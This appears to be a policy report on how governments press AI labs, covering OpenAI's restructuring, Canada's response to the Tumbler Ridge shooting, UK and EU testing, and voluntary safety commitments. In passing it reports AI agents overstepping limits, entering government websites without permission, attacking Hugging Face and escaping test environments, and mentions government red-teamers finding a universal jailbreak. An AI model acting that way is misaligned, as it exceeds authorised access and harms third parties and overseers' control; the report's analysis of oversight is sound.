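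Nobody can yet run a similar study on AI, because officials have made too few decisions about too few labs. Ball's move to OpenAI isn't a test either, because Ball worked in the White House in 2025, before the administration began checking new models, and had publicly criticised both the industry and the government before joining the company.

Financial News (2026) reported that Christiano's move to OpenAI's board renewed the suspicion that companies recruit officials to influence regulation. But in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Few people who wanted to please a new employer would publish that criticism on joining. The statement is weaker evidence about Christiano's earlier decisions in government, and the board has its own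 reasons to welcome a respected critic.

### Can the government do without them?

The government has a strong case for hiring people from the labs as testers. The labs keep much of what they know about training and safeguards secret, and few people outside them have worked on the most capable models. CAISI's small budget and rapid changes of director make it harder for the agency to train its own experts. If CAISI refuses to hire anyone who has worked at a leading lab, it will have to rely more on what the labs choose to tell it.

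Universities and security companies can fill part of the gap. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, did not need to have worked at Anthropic to assess what attackers could do with the Fable 5 jailbreak. But outsiders usually see a model only when a lab or an official lets them. Knowledge from a lab also becomes outdated within a year or two.

The same argument is much weaker for political advisers with large investments. Sacks and Krishnan understood the technology business, but the government could have used that knowledge without giving them a say in policy. It can ask investors what a delay would cost and leave the decision to someone with no financial stake in it. Some successful investors might refuse to serve if they had to sell everything, as defenders of the waivers could argue, but that is a better reason to put them on an advisory council than to let them run the policy.

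The studies of other industries give mixed evidence on whether the revolving door weakens government. They suggest that access has a market value, that some officials favour future employers, and that others work harder to impress them. The AI cases are also mixed. Sacks helped to weaken a testing order, while Christiano has called for stronger oversight while serving on a company's board.

In 2025 and 2026, the administration did the opposite of what this evidence would suggest. It waived the conflict-of-interest law for an investor who helped set policy for the whole industry, but removed a researcher, Burns, as director of the testing centre, reportedly because of ties to one company. It could have kept Burns and asked a deputy to handle all tests of Anthropic's models. That would have been awkward, since Anthropic is one of the most important labs, but the centre would have had a director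 who had worked on such models when the dispute over Fable 5 began two months later.

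## How do US states and other governments press AI labs?

In 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, not to object to a change in its corporate structure. They made their agreement conditional on written safety terms. No White House office is publicly known to have obtained such detailed terms from OpenAI. Governments outside Washington often have less power over AI labs than the Commerce Department does, so what they obtain depends heavily on what a lab needs from them.

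### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. It later ran its business through a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed that the nonprofit no longer oversee the business.

Charity law gave the two officials their influence. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts and protects their assets, even when the nonprofit is incorporated in another state.

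Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. OpenAI dropped its first plan in May 2025 after discussions with both offices and with other nonprofit groups, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would stay in control and the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which has to consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders.

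Negotiations over the new plan lasted until late October. The agreement with California, published by the California Attorney General (2025), and the commitments announced in Delaware contain these main safety terms:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
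- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Senior staff of the company will be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' written notice before certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control. California can hire experts to review them at the nonprofit's expense.

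The power to halt a release was not a new concession. The California agreement states that the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, which the nonprofit's board had set out in September 2024. The attorneys general prevented the restructuring from weakening an existing safeguard, but they did not make OpenAI adopt a stricter test for its models.

The agreement also has gaps. OpenAI must tell California in advance if it materially changes the committee's authority, but the 21-day period does not cover such a change. Several of the nonprofit's controls last only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and its board may give them up.

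Critics disagreed about how much the officials had achieved. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the Not For Private Gain campaign against the plan, counted 20 concessions. It called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. His objection is strong, because a committee that can stop a release protects the public only if its members are willing to stop one, and no agreement with a state can guarantee that.

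The first term of California's agreement is unrelated to safety and keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. Altman had personally assured Bonta that the company would stay and expand there, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Asianet Newsable. An official whose consent a company badly needs can ask for jobs as easily as for safeguards, and outsiders cannot tell whether the official gave up some of one to get the other.

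The attorneys general had most of their influence before October 28, 2025, when Jennings announced that she would not object to OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI then completed the restructuring, which made it easier to raise money. California can still take a dispute over the agreement to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. But neither state can now press OpenAI by withholding consent to that restructuring, and most other labs did not begin as charities.

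### Letters about chatbots and children

During the review, the attorneys general were also pressing OpenAI about its chatbot. On August 25, 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies after reports that chatbots had held sexual conversations with children. They demanded policies with guardrails against sexualising children, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*. The letter ended by warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

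Bonta and Jennings sent OpenAI a separate letter on September 5, after meeting its lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware. They cited the suicide of a young Californian who had talked to ChatGPT at length, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They argued that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and said their offices would enforce this requirement.

That argument connected the chatbot to the restructuring. OpenAI was awaiting approval from the two officials who wrote the letter, so it had an obvious reason to answer quickly. Later that month Bonta said he was "encouraged" after speaking with Altman, and thought OpenAI was working urgently on changes, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). But the parents of the boy who died had sued OpenAI in August, so the company might have made the same changes without the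 letter.

On this subject, OpenAI promises in the October agreement only to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The terms on the company's structure are much more precise, perhaps because the officials had a year to negotiate them and less than two months to deal with the chatbot.

A third letter, in December 2025, was more specific. It came from 42 attorneys general and went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Delaware signed, but California is not among the signatories listed in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The officials were concerned about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) summarised what they wanted, including:

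- safety tests and independent audits
- procedures for recalling a faulty product
- a permanent warning on the screen where the user types
- named executives responsible for the problem.

The companies had until January 16, 2026, to commit to changes. The attorneys general could not fine a company for missing that date. They would have had to sue and convince a court that the company had broken an existing law, such as one that protects children or consumers.

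A threat like this depends on the strength of the state laws behind it. In November 2025, Bonta and a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to override state laws on AI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress* (2025). They had a policy reason to object and were also defending their own bargaining position with AI labs.

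States can also go beyond requests and sue. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June for misuse linked to violence, but had not told the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, says that some employees had wanted to report the account and that no clear legal framework required the company to do so.

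Canada's ministers therefore could not accuse OpenAI of breaking a reporting law, but they could threaten to pass one. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, summoned the company's safety staff to Ottawa to explain when it alerts the police (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). He and the ministers for justice, public safety and culture met them on February 24. Solomon later recalled telling them to "protect our children or the hammer comes down", according to iNFOnews.ca.

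Two days after the meeting, OpenAI put four commitments in writing. In the letter, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, acknowledged that OpenAI would have reported the account to the police under its current rules. Global News reported that Solomon welcomed the commitments but complained that they lacked a detailed plan. He asked to speak to Altman.

They spoke by video on March 4. Solomon then announced several further promises, which Global News lists in *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). The table separates what ministers asked for from what OpenAI was already doing.

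| Promise | What is known about its origin |
|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for reporting users to the police | OpenAI dated the main change to "several months ago" and promised to keep improving the criteria with Canada |
| A direct contact for Canadian police | The ministers requested it, according to OpenAI's letter |
| Directing distressed users to local help | OpenAI described it as an expansion of an existing commitment |
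| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI had found that the shooter had a second account |
| A review of older cases under the new criteria | Solomon asked for it on March 4 and said that Altman agreed |
| A report on the new detection systems | Solomon announced it after the call |

Ministers can clearly take credit for the police contact. Their influence on the reporting criteria is harder to establish, because OpenAI's letter suggests the company had loosened them before the shooting. Under the looser criteria, a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI considers the threat serious.

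The review of older cases could have mattered most. OpenAI had banned the account in June 2025. If OpenAI changed its criteria that autumn, rechecking earlier bans then might have led it to alert the police before the attack. But the report that OpenAI promised this review comes from Solomon. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson, asked about the call, described other steps and did not specifically confirm the review. BetaKit also found that Altman's commitments closely resembled those in the earlier letter.

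Solomon did obtain some outside scrutiny of OpenAI. In April he said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of the company's "protocols" and was writing a report (Narcity, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). Altman publicly apologised to the town that month (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026).

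The ministers were less successful at getting information. By early March OpenAI had not shown the government what the shooter and ChatGPT had written to each other. In September the American magazine *Mother Jones* published details of the alleged conversations. Solomon then admitted he had not known their extent, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister not aware of specifics* (2026). He had negotiated over OpenAI's reporting criteria without seeing the conversations in the case that had exposed their weakness. A police investigation was under way, which may have limited what the company could share.

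#### From a threat to a bill

In June the government introduced Bill C-34. It would require companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have a crisis protocol for conversations about suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). The culture minister, Marc Miller, who had attended the February meeting, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a parliamentary committee in December. Changes to the text were likely, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Parliament had not passed the bill by December 5.

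Canadian law requires the justice minister to publish a statement on how each government bill might affect constitutional rights. The statement for this bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), discusses freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches, among other rights. Nobody had to publish such an analysis of the February meetings, in which ministers pressed a company to pass more of its users' conversations to the police, and the meetings never received that kind of examination.

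Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that a lower, mandatory threshold for reporting could harm privacy, and compared such a requirement to expecting Google to monitor emails. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Geist later raised concerns directly with Parliament, including that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations (Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*).

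British Columbia apparently did not think OpenAI's promises had settled the matter. In July it hired law firms in Vancouver and California to explore how to hold OpenAI accountable, according to Global News' *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. Its attorney general has also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported.

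### Britain: access in exchange for expertise

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to examine a model before release. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, and the institute depends on that offer. Britain also helped collect wider promises from companies at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

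The offer took time to produce results. In April 2024 Politico reported that most labs had still not let the institute test their models before release. That autumn the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, and did the same with OpenAI's o1 in December.

Labs cooperate partly because the testers are useful to them. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute had attacked its safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI had given the institute prototypes and versions of its models without the usual refusals for this work. Anthropic reported redesigning part of its safeguards because government testers had found a universal jailbreak. Without such help, a lab would have to pay for the testing or leave the flaws for attackers to find, and few private testers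 know as much about biological weapons as a government does.

A good result from the institute may also reassure customers and other governments. This gives the institute some influence, but the lab still decides which version to hand over and how long the testers get. Labs might give less access to an institute that embarrassed them too often, although they would gain little from one that never found any problems.

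British testers also depend on the US government's willingness to let them test American models. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from them. An American lab that receives conflicting requests from the two governments has much more to fear from its own government, because the Commerce Department can restrict its exports, a power the British institute lacks.

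### The European Union: talks before fines

The European Commission's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had binding duties since August 2025, with extra duties for the most capable models. The office has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026.

In the first year, the European Commission relied on a voluntary code of practice that independent experts had drafted with input from companies and others. Labs that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, while labs that refuse have to show this another way and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission also promised to assume good faith from signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment.

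The code is less voluntary than an American testing agreement because the duties behind it are compulsory. Meta could reject the code without being fined, but it still had to comply with the Act.

The Act also provides for informal talks. Before the Commission demands that a lab reduce a serious risk, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the lab offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. A lab that then broke them could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This solves one problem with the promises Canada obtained, since everyone would know what the company had agreed to and the penalty for not complying.

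Anthropic's Mythos model showed the limits of these powers. Nearly all the organisations that first received it were American, while most duties under the Act apply to models offered in Europe. European officials also had reason to want the model supplied, which is unusual for a regulator, because it could help European banks and utilities find flaws in their own software. The Act allows the Commission to examine, restrict or withdraw a model, but not to make a company supply one. The AI Office could do little more than talk to Anthropic about access, and during the export controls in June the company also needed Washington's permission to grant it.

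### China: the regulatory summons

Chinese officials have a standard procedure, called *yuetan* (roughly "an appointment to talk"), for pressing a company. They summon its managers, describe what is wrong and say what must change. In 2015 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules for using *yuetan* with online news services. At least two officials must attend and keep a record, and a company that doesn't correct the problem can be fined, suspended or stripped of its licence.

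The regulator applied the method to AI in March 2021. Together with the police ministry, it had 11 companies called in over voice-chat apps and "deepfakes", realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI. The companies included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which now develop some of China's leading AI models. Officials told them to assess the security of such services themselves, to correct any problems, and to report to the government before adding features that could influence or mobilise the public.

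The summons came 22 months before China's binding regulation on deepfakes and similar technology took effect in January 2023. Chinese officials thus did roughly what Tim Wu recommends for new industries. But contesting a bad threat in public or in court is far riskier for a Chinese company than for an American one. The official announcement is often the only account of what happened at the meeting, so it is hard to know whether the companies objected or what they changed.

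Solomon's meeting in February looked much like a *yuetan*, with a minister summoning a company, criticising it and demanding changes. But OpenAI could give journalists its own account of the meeting and wait for Parliament to debate a law, while a Chinese company has to assume that the officials in the room can already punish it.

### Speed, publicity and the penalty for refusal

| Case | Speed | Publicity | Penalty for refusal |
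|---|---|---|---|
| California and Delaware, restructuring | Just over a year | Private talks, published terms | The states could try to block the restructuring |
| Canada, Tumbler Ridge | Two days from meeting to written promises | Public threats, conversations withheld | A possible future law |
| Britain, model testing | More than a year from the offer to the first joint tests | Some results published | No legal penalty; loss of expert help and goodwill |
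| EU, code of practice | A year of voluntary cooperation before enforcement | Public code and list of signatories | More scrutiny, and fines for breaking the Act |
| China, deepfake summons | No known date for the companies' changes | Announced by the government | Fines, suspension or loss of a licence under internet rules |

Canada got an answer fastest, but most of OpenAI's promises were ones it had already begun to carry out or could interpret for itself. The attorneys general took more than a year and obtained precise terms that a court can enforce. Their resources and leverage help explain the difference, as well as the extra time. Jennings and Bonta had lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the company's plans, and OpenAI could not comfortably proceed without their approval. Solomon faced a grieving public, and OpenAI did not need his approval.

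Publicity helped Canada get a quick response, since OpenAI could hardly appear indifferent to the deaths of children. It was less useful for checking that response, because the minister and the company described their call differently and published no joint text. The states instead negotiated mostly in private and then released the terms, so anyone can see which promises are firm and which are vague.

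Governments do not always need a severe penalty to get labs to cooperate. Britain has none, but labs still give it models before release because its testers' work is useful to them. This approach works for finding flaws that a lab wants to fix anyway, but it would probably not get a lab to do something that would seriously harm its interests, such as cancelling a release. For that, a government would need a power like those in the EU's Act.

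## Do labs change their conduct when officials ask?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight safety promises to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. Researchers who looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 could confirm only about half of what the average company had promised. Promises are the easiest part of this question to study because anyone can compare them with what a company later did. It is much harder to tell whether a company kept a promise because officials had asked.

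### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration obtained the promises through meetings and the prospect of binding rules. In May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. On July 21, President Biden announced commitments from these four companies and from Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. Officials were also preparing an executive order, and the White House said it would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe".

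The companies promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release to find dangers
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- help people recognise sound and images made with AI, for example through watermarks
- publish their models' abilities, limits and appropriate uses
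- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- use AI to work on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market, so it did not apply to products the companies were already selling when they signed. For the September group, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

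The promises were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. Biden's executive order that October covered some of these issues, but the promises remained in place after President Trump revoked the order. The White House had never set up a way to check whether companies were keeping them.

### Seoul and the first testing agreements

The promises companies made around the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul were stricter on paper. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists twenty signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three Chinese companies. Each agreed to publish a safety framework setting thresholds for intolerable risks, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a risk below its threshold.

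By November 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. The eight that had not included all three Chinese companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria based partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field.

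Their more serious complaint was that the wording was often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. Each company also chose its own thresholds. A lab could therefore keep the promise to publish a framework without limiting itself much.

The Seoul promises may still have a lasting effect through the law. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly includes the safety frameworks labs promised there in companies' reporting duties. A lab that wrote a vague framework to satisfy a summit may later have to explain it to a regulator.

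The first American testing agreements were narrower. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, direct access to their models to assess risks. The arrangement continued after the change of president and covered five labs by May 2026.

The testing agreements probably lasted partly because they were specific. Testers notice immediately if a lab fails to hand over a model, but nobody was as well placed to notice if a company neglected its promise to study risks to society.

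### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check. It divides the eight commitments into 30 parts, each taken word for word from the original text, and gives a company one point for each part that the company's own publications show it has carried out.

Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 parts, which made 480 decisions each. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers blamed many of the disagreements on the wording of the promises. It is hard to say, for instance, how much a company must do to have "advanced" privacy.

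The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for dealing with threats from its own staff.

Results for individual parts of the promises varied even more.

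| Part of the promise | Companies with evidence | Basis for the points |
|---|---|---|
| Report models' abilities | 16 of 16 | Companies' own publications |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute |
| Share information with government | 2 of 16 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements |
| Test for every listed type of risk | 2 of 16 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests |
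| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 | Google's and Inflection's descriptions of their teams' powers |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | None found |

A high score does not always mean that a promise changed anything. Every company reported its models' abilities, which it already had a commercial reason to advertise. Watermarking and similar methods had the highest average, 92%, but that includes full marks for the half of the companies to which the promise did not apply, because they did not make models that produced sound or images.

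The low scores should also be read with caution, because the researchers used only what companies had published about themselves, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. A lab has a good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, so some of the eleven zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Other scores may be too generous. Meta received a point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

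In an earlier check in 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more progress on testing and watermarks than on sharing information. The two checks broadly agree, but both depend on what companies chose to disclose.

### What assessments in 2026 add

The newer assessments measure somewhat different things. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). But AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) summarised the result as the industry as a whole failing to deal with "existential" threats. The index partly reflects the priorities of an institute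 that campaigns on these dangers. It also considered matters that the 2023 promises did not cover, such as military work.

Krishan reports that the index found companies had reversed earlier bans on military use and abandoned some of their "red lines". In the same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described a review, probably the same index, that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The 2025 study could not have detected these changes because it scored each company only once.

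*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers an explanation for the retreat. It rates the design of several AI governance systems on six dimensions and gives leading labs' voluntary commitments a "failing" rating on four. Companies can revise their promises on their own and do not have to justify their safety decisions to any outside body. If one lab lowers its standards, its competitors have a commercial reason to follow. The ratings assess the promises on paper and do not measure how often labs break them.

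### Why cause is hard to establish

Even a company that keeps every promise may only be doing what it had already planned. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed their behavior. Without such a report, outsiders must choose among at least five explanations for a safety measure.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
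|---|---|
| Pressure from officials | The measure matches a particular request, follows it closely and weakens when officials lose interest |
| The lab's own findings | The test results are older than the decision, and the measure deals with the problem they revealed |
| Commercial interest | The measure protects sales or saves money, and the lab would take it even if officials did not care |
| Bad publicity | The measure follows news coverage and is easy for the public to see, even if it does little about the danger |
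| Expected law | The measure resembles a pending bill, and the lab loses interest if the bill fails |

These explanations often overlap. An official may ask for a test, the test may reveal a flaw, and the lab may fix it because customers would be angry if they found it. In that case the official's request was necessary, but it was not the lab's only reason for acting. Labs also have several reasons to comply with the same request, including fear that an order will follow and agreement with the request itself.

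Internal records would be the best evidence. If a lab decided on a delay on Monday and officials first called on Wednesday, the call cannot have caused the delay. Such records usually become public only through lawsuits, investigations or leaks. A lab's public explanation is less useful, since few companies want to admit that they acted out of fear or embarrassment.

Comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign can also help show how much a pledge changed conduct. In an invented example, signatories follow an average of 10 out of 30 safety practices before a pledge and 18 afterwards, while similar companies that did not sign go from 8 to 13 over the same period. The companies that did not sign added five practices without the pledge, so it can explain only about three of the eight that signatories added.

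Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether the White House commitments changed how labs behave. Wang and colleagues found that the July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average and the September group 45%, but they suspected that the first group's business practices had already suited the promises better. Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign could also understate the effect of government pressure, because those companies might improve their safety to avoid a future law.

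Officials' effect on a lab is easiest to see when they make a specific demand and the lab had planned to do something else. The clearest case is Fable 5. Anthropic kept the model online until the Commerce Department's order arrived, then withdrew it within hours. OpenAI attributed the limited preview of GPT-5.6 to a government request, and *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the same reason. The two delays labs announced in the autumn of 2026 are much harder to explain.

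### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined other AI executives for lunch at the White House.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the delay by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

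Events of the previous week support this account. OpenAI had disclosed cases of its AI agents going beyond their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission, and had then paused training its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. A model that kept trying harder to finish its tasks could well have made this problem worse.

No public report describes officials asking OpenAI to hold the model back, though the timing raises the suspicion that the company wanted to please the White House or avoid awkward questions there. The administration was not pushing for a slowdown. Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, predicted that the visiting executives were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded". On the day of the lunch, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

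The date may have another explanation. OpenAI held its annual conference for software developers on the same Tuesday, with a keynote by its chief executive, Sam Altman. A company would normally want to show a new model at such an event. If OpenAI had planned to launch the model there, it would have had to announce a delay by Monday whether or not Brockman was going to Washington. Missing the conference also hurt OpenAI commercially, which makes it less likely that the delay was just for show.

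Bad publicity is a stronger explanation for the delay than official pressure. The delay followed a weekend of alarming news about AI agents breaking into outside systems. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a September 29 *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Reporters usually ask a company for comment before publishing such a story, so OpenAI may have known about the story when it announced the delay. Releasing a model that week over its researchers' objections would have looked very bad.

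OpenAI was also facing a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Altman's own explanation, given in a television interview on Tuesday, was that OpenAI needed to be able to make confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety".

Most likely, the researchers found a real problem, and the bad publicity made their advice harder to overrule. Dated test results or a written safety standard from before the headlines would help confirm this. If OpenAI had released earlier models with similar results, publicity would seem more important. An email from a White House official asking for a delay would overturn this explanation, but no such email is public.

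### What the White House lunch produced

The lunch on September 29 produced a two-page voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among them.

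The accord describes four layers of protection, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and that prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
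4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The wording about hacking came after three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, made embarrassing disclosures that their models had gone beyond their test environments.

Trump called the voluntary accord on AI standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but officials announced no way of enforcing it. Instead, Trump said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have some reason to report one another's failures, but they may also prefer to stay quiet to avoid scrutiny of their own.

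The accord may have been the industry's idea. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cites an unnamed source who said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg said publicly that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles. If these accounts are right, the accord is a poor example of officials changing labs' conduct and looks more like companies offering something modest while the public and Congress were asking for more.

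Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start", and its text leaves open whether the four steps might become law. However, Trump opposed new AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who also attended, said that technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. The companies therefore had little reason to expect a federal law soon, though they could still expect lawsuits. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Outside audits and board reports might help a company defend itself in court, so a signatory could want them whatever the White House thought.

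Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the measures, or had previously promised them, in some form. OpenAI, for instance, already had a safety committee that could halt a release. If researchers assess the accord in two years and find that the companies have taken every measure, they will still need to know which ones were in place before it.

The accord corrects only some of the weaknesses of the 2023 promises. Wang and colleagues had recommended that commitments be precise, suit the companies making them and let the public check the results. The 2026 text suits its signatories better because it concerns companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. It was not very precise at first, but Stan reports that the companies agreed to deadlines in December. The main gap is public checking, since the auditors are to report to a committee of the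 company's own board and the published terms don't oblige anyone to release their findings.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Jia's doubt fits what happened with the 2023 promises, which companies kept most visibly when it was easy or commercially useful.

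Trump said the executives had also agreed at the lunch to provide more money for local schools or reduce energy costs near their data centres, which had met opposition across the country. He said he would choose someone to oversee the accord, and five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

### Anthropic delays training a model

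On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed training its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, while Anthropic improved security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

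If Amodei's statement is accurate, Anthropic had not just discovered something alarming. The lab's own findings could still be the explanation, because a company can decide from months of small problems that its precautions are inadequate. Amodei does not say in the statement whether officials had asked for a delay.

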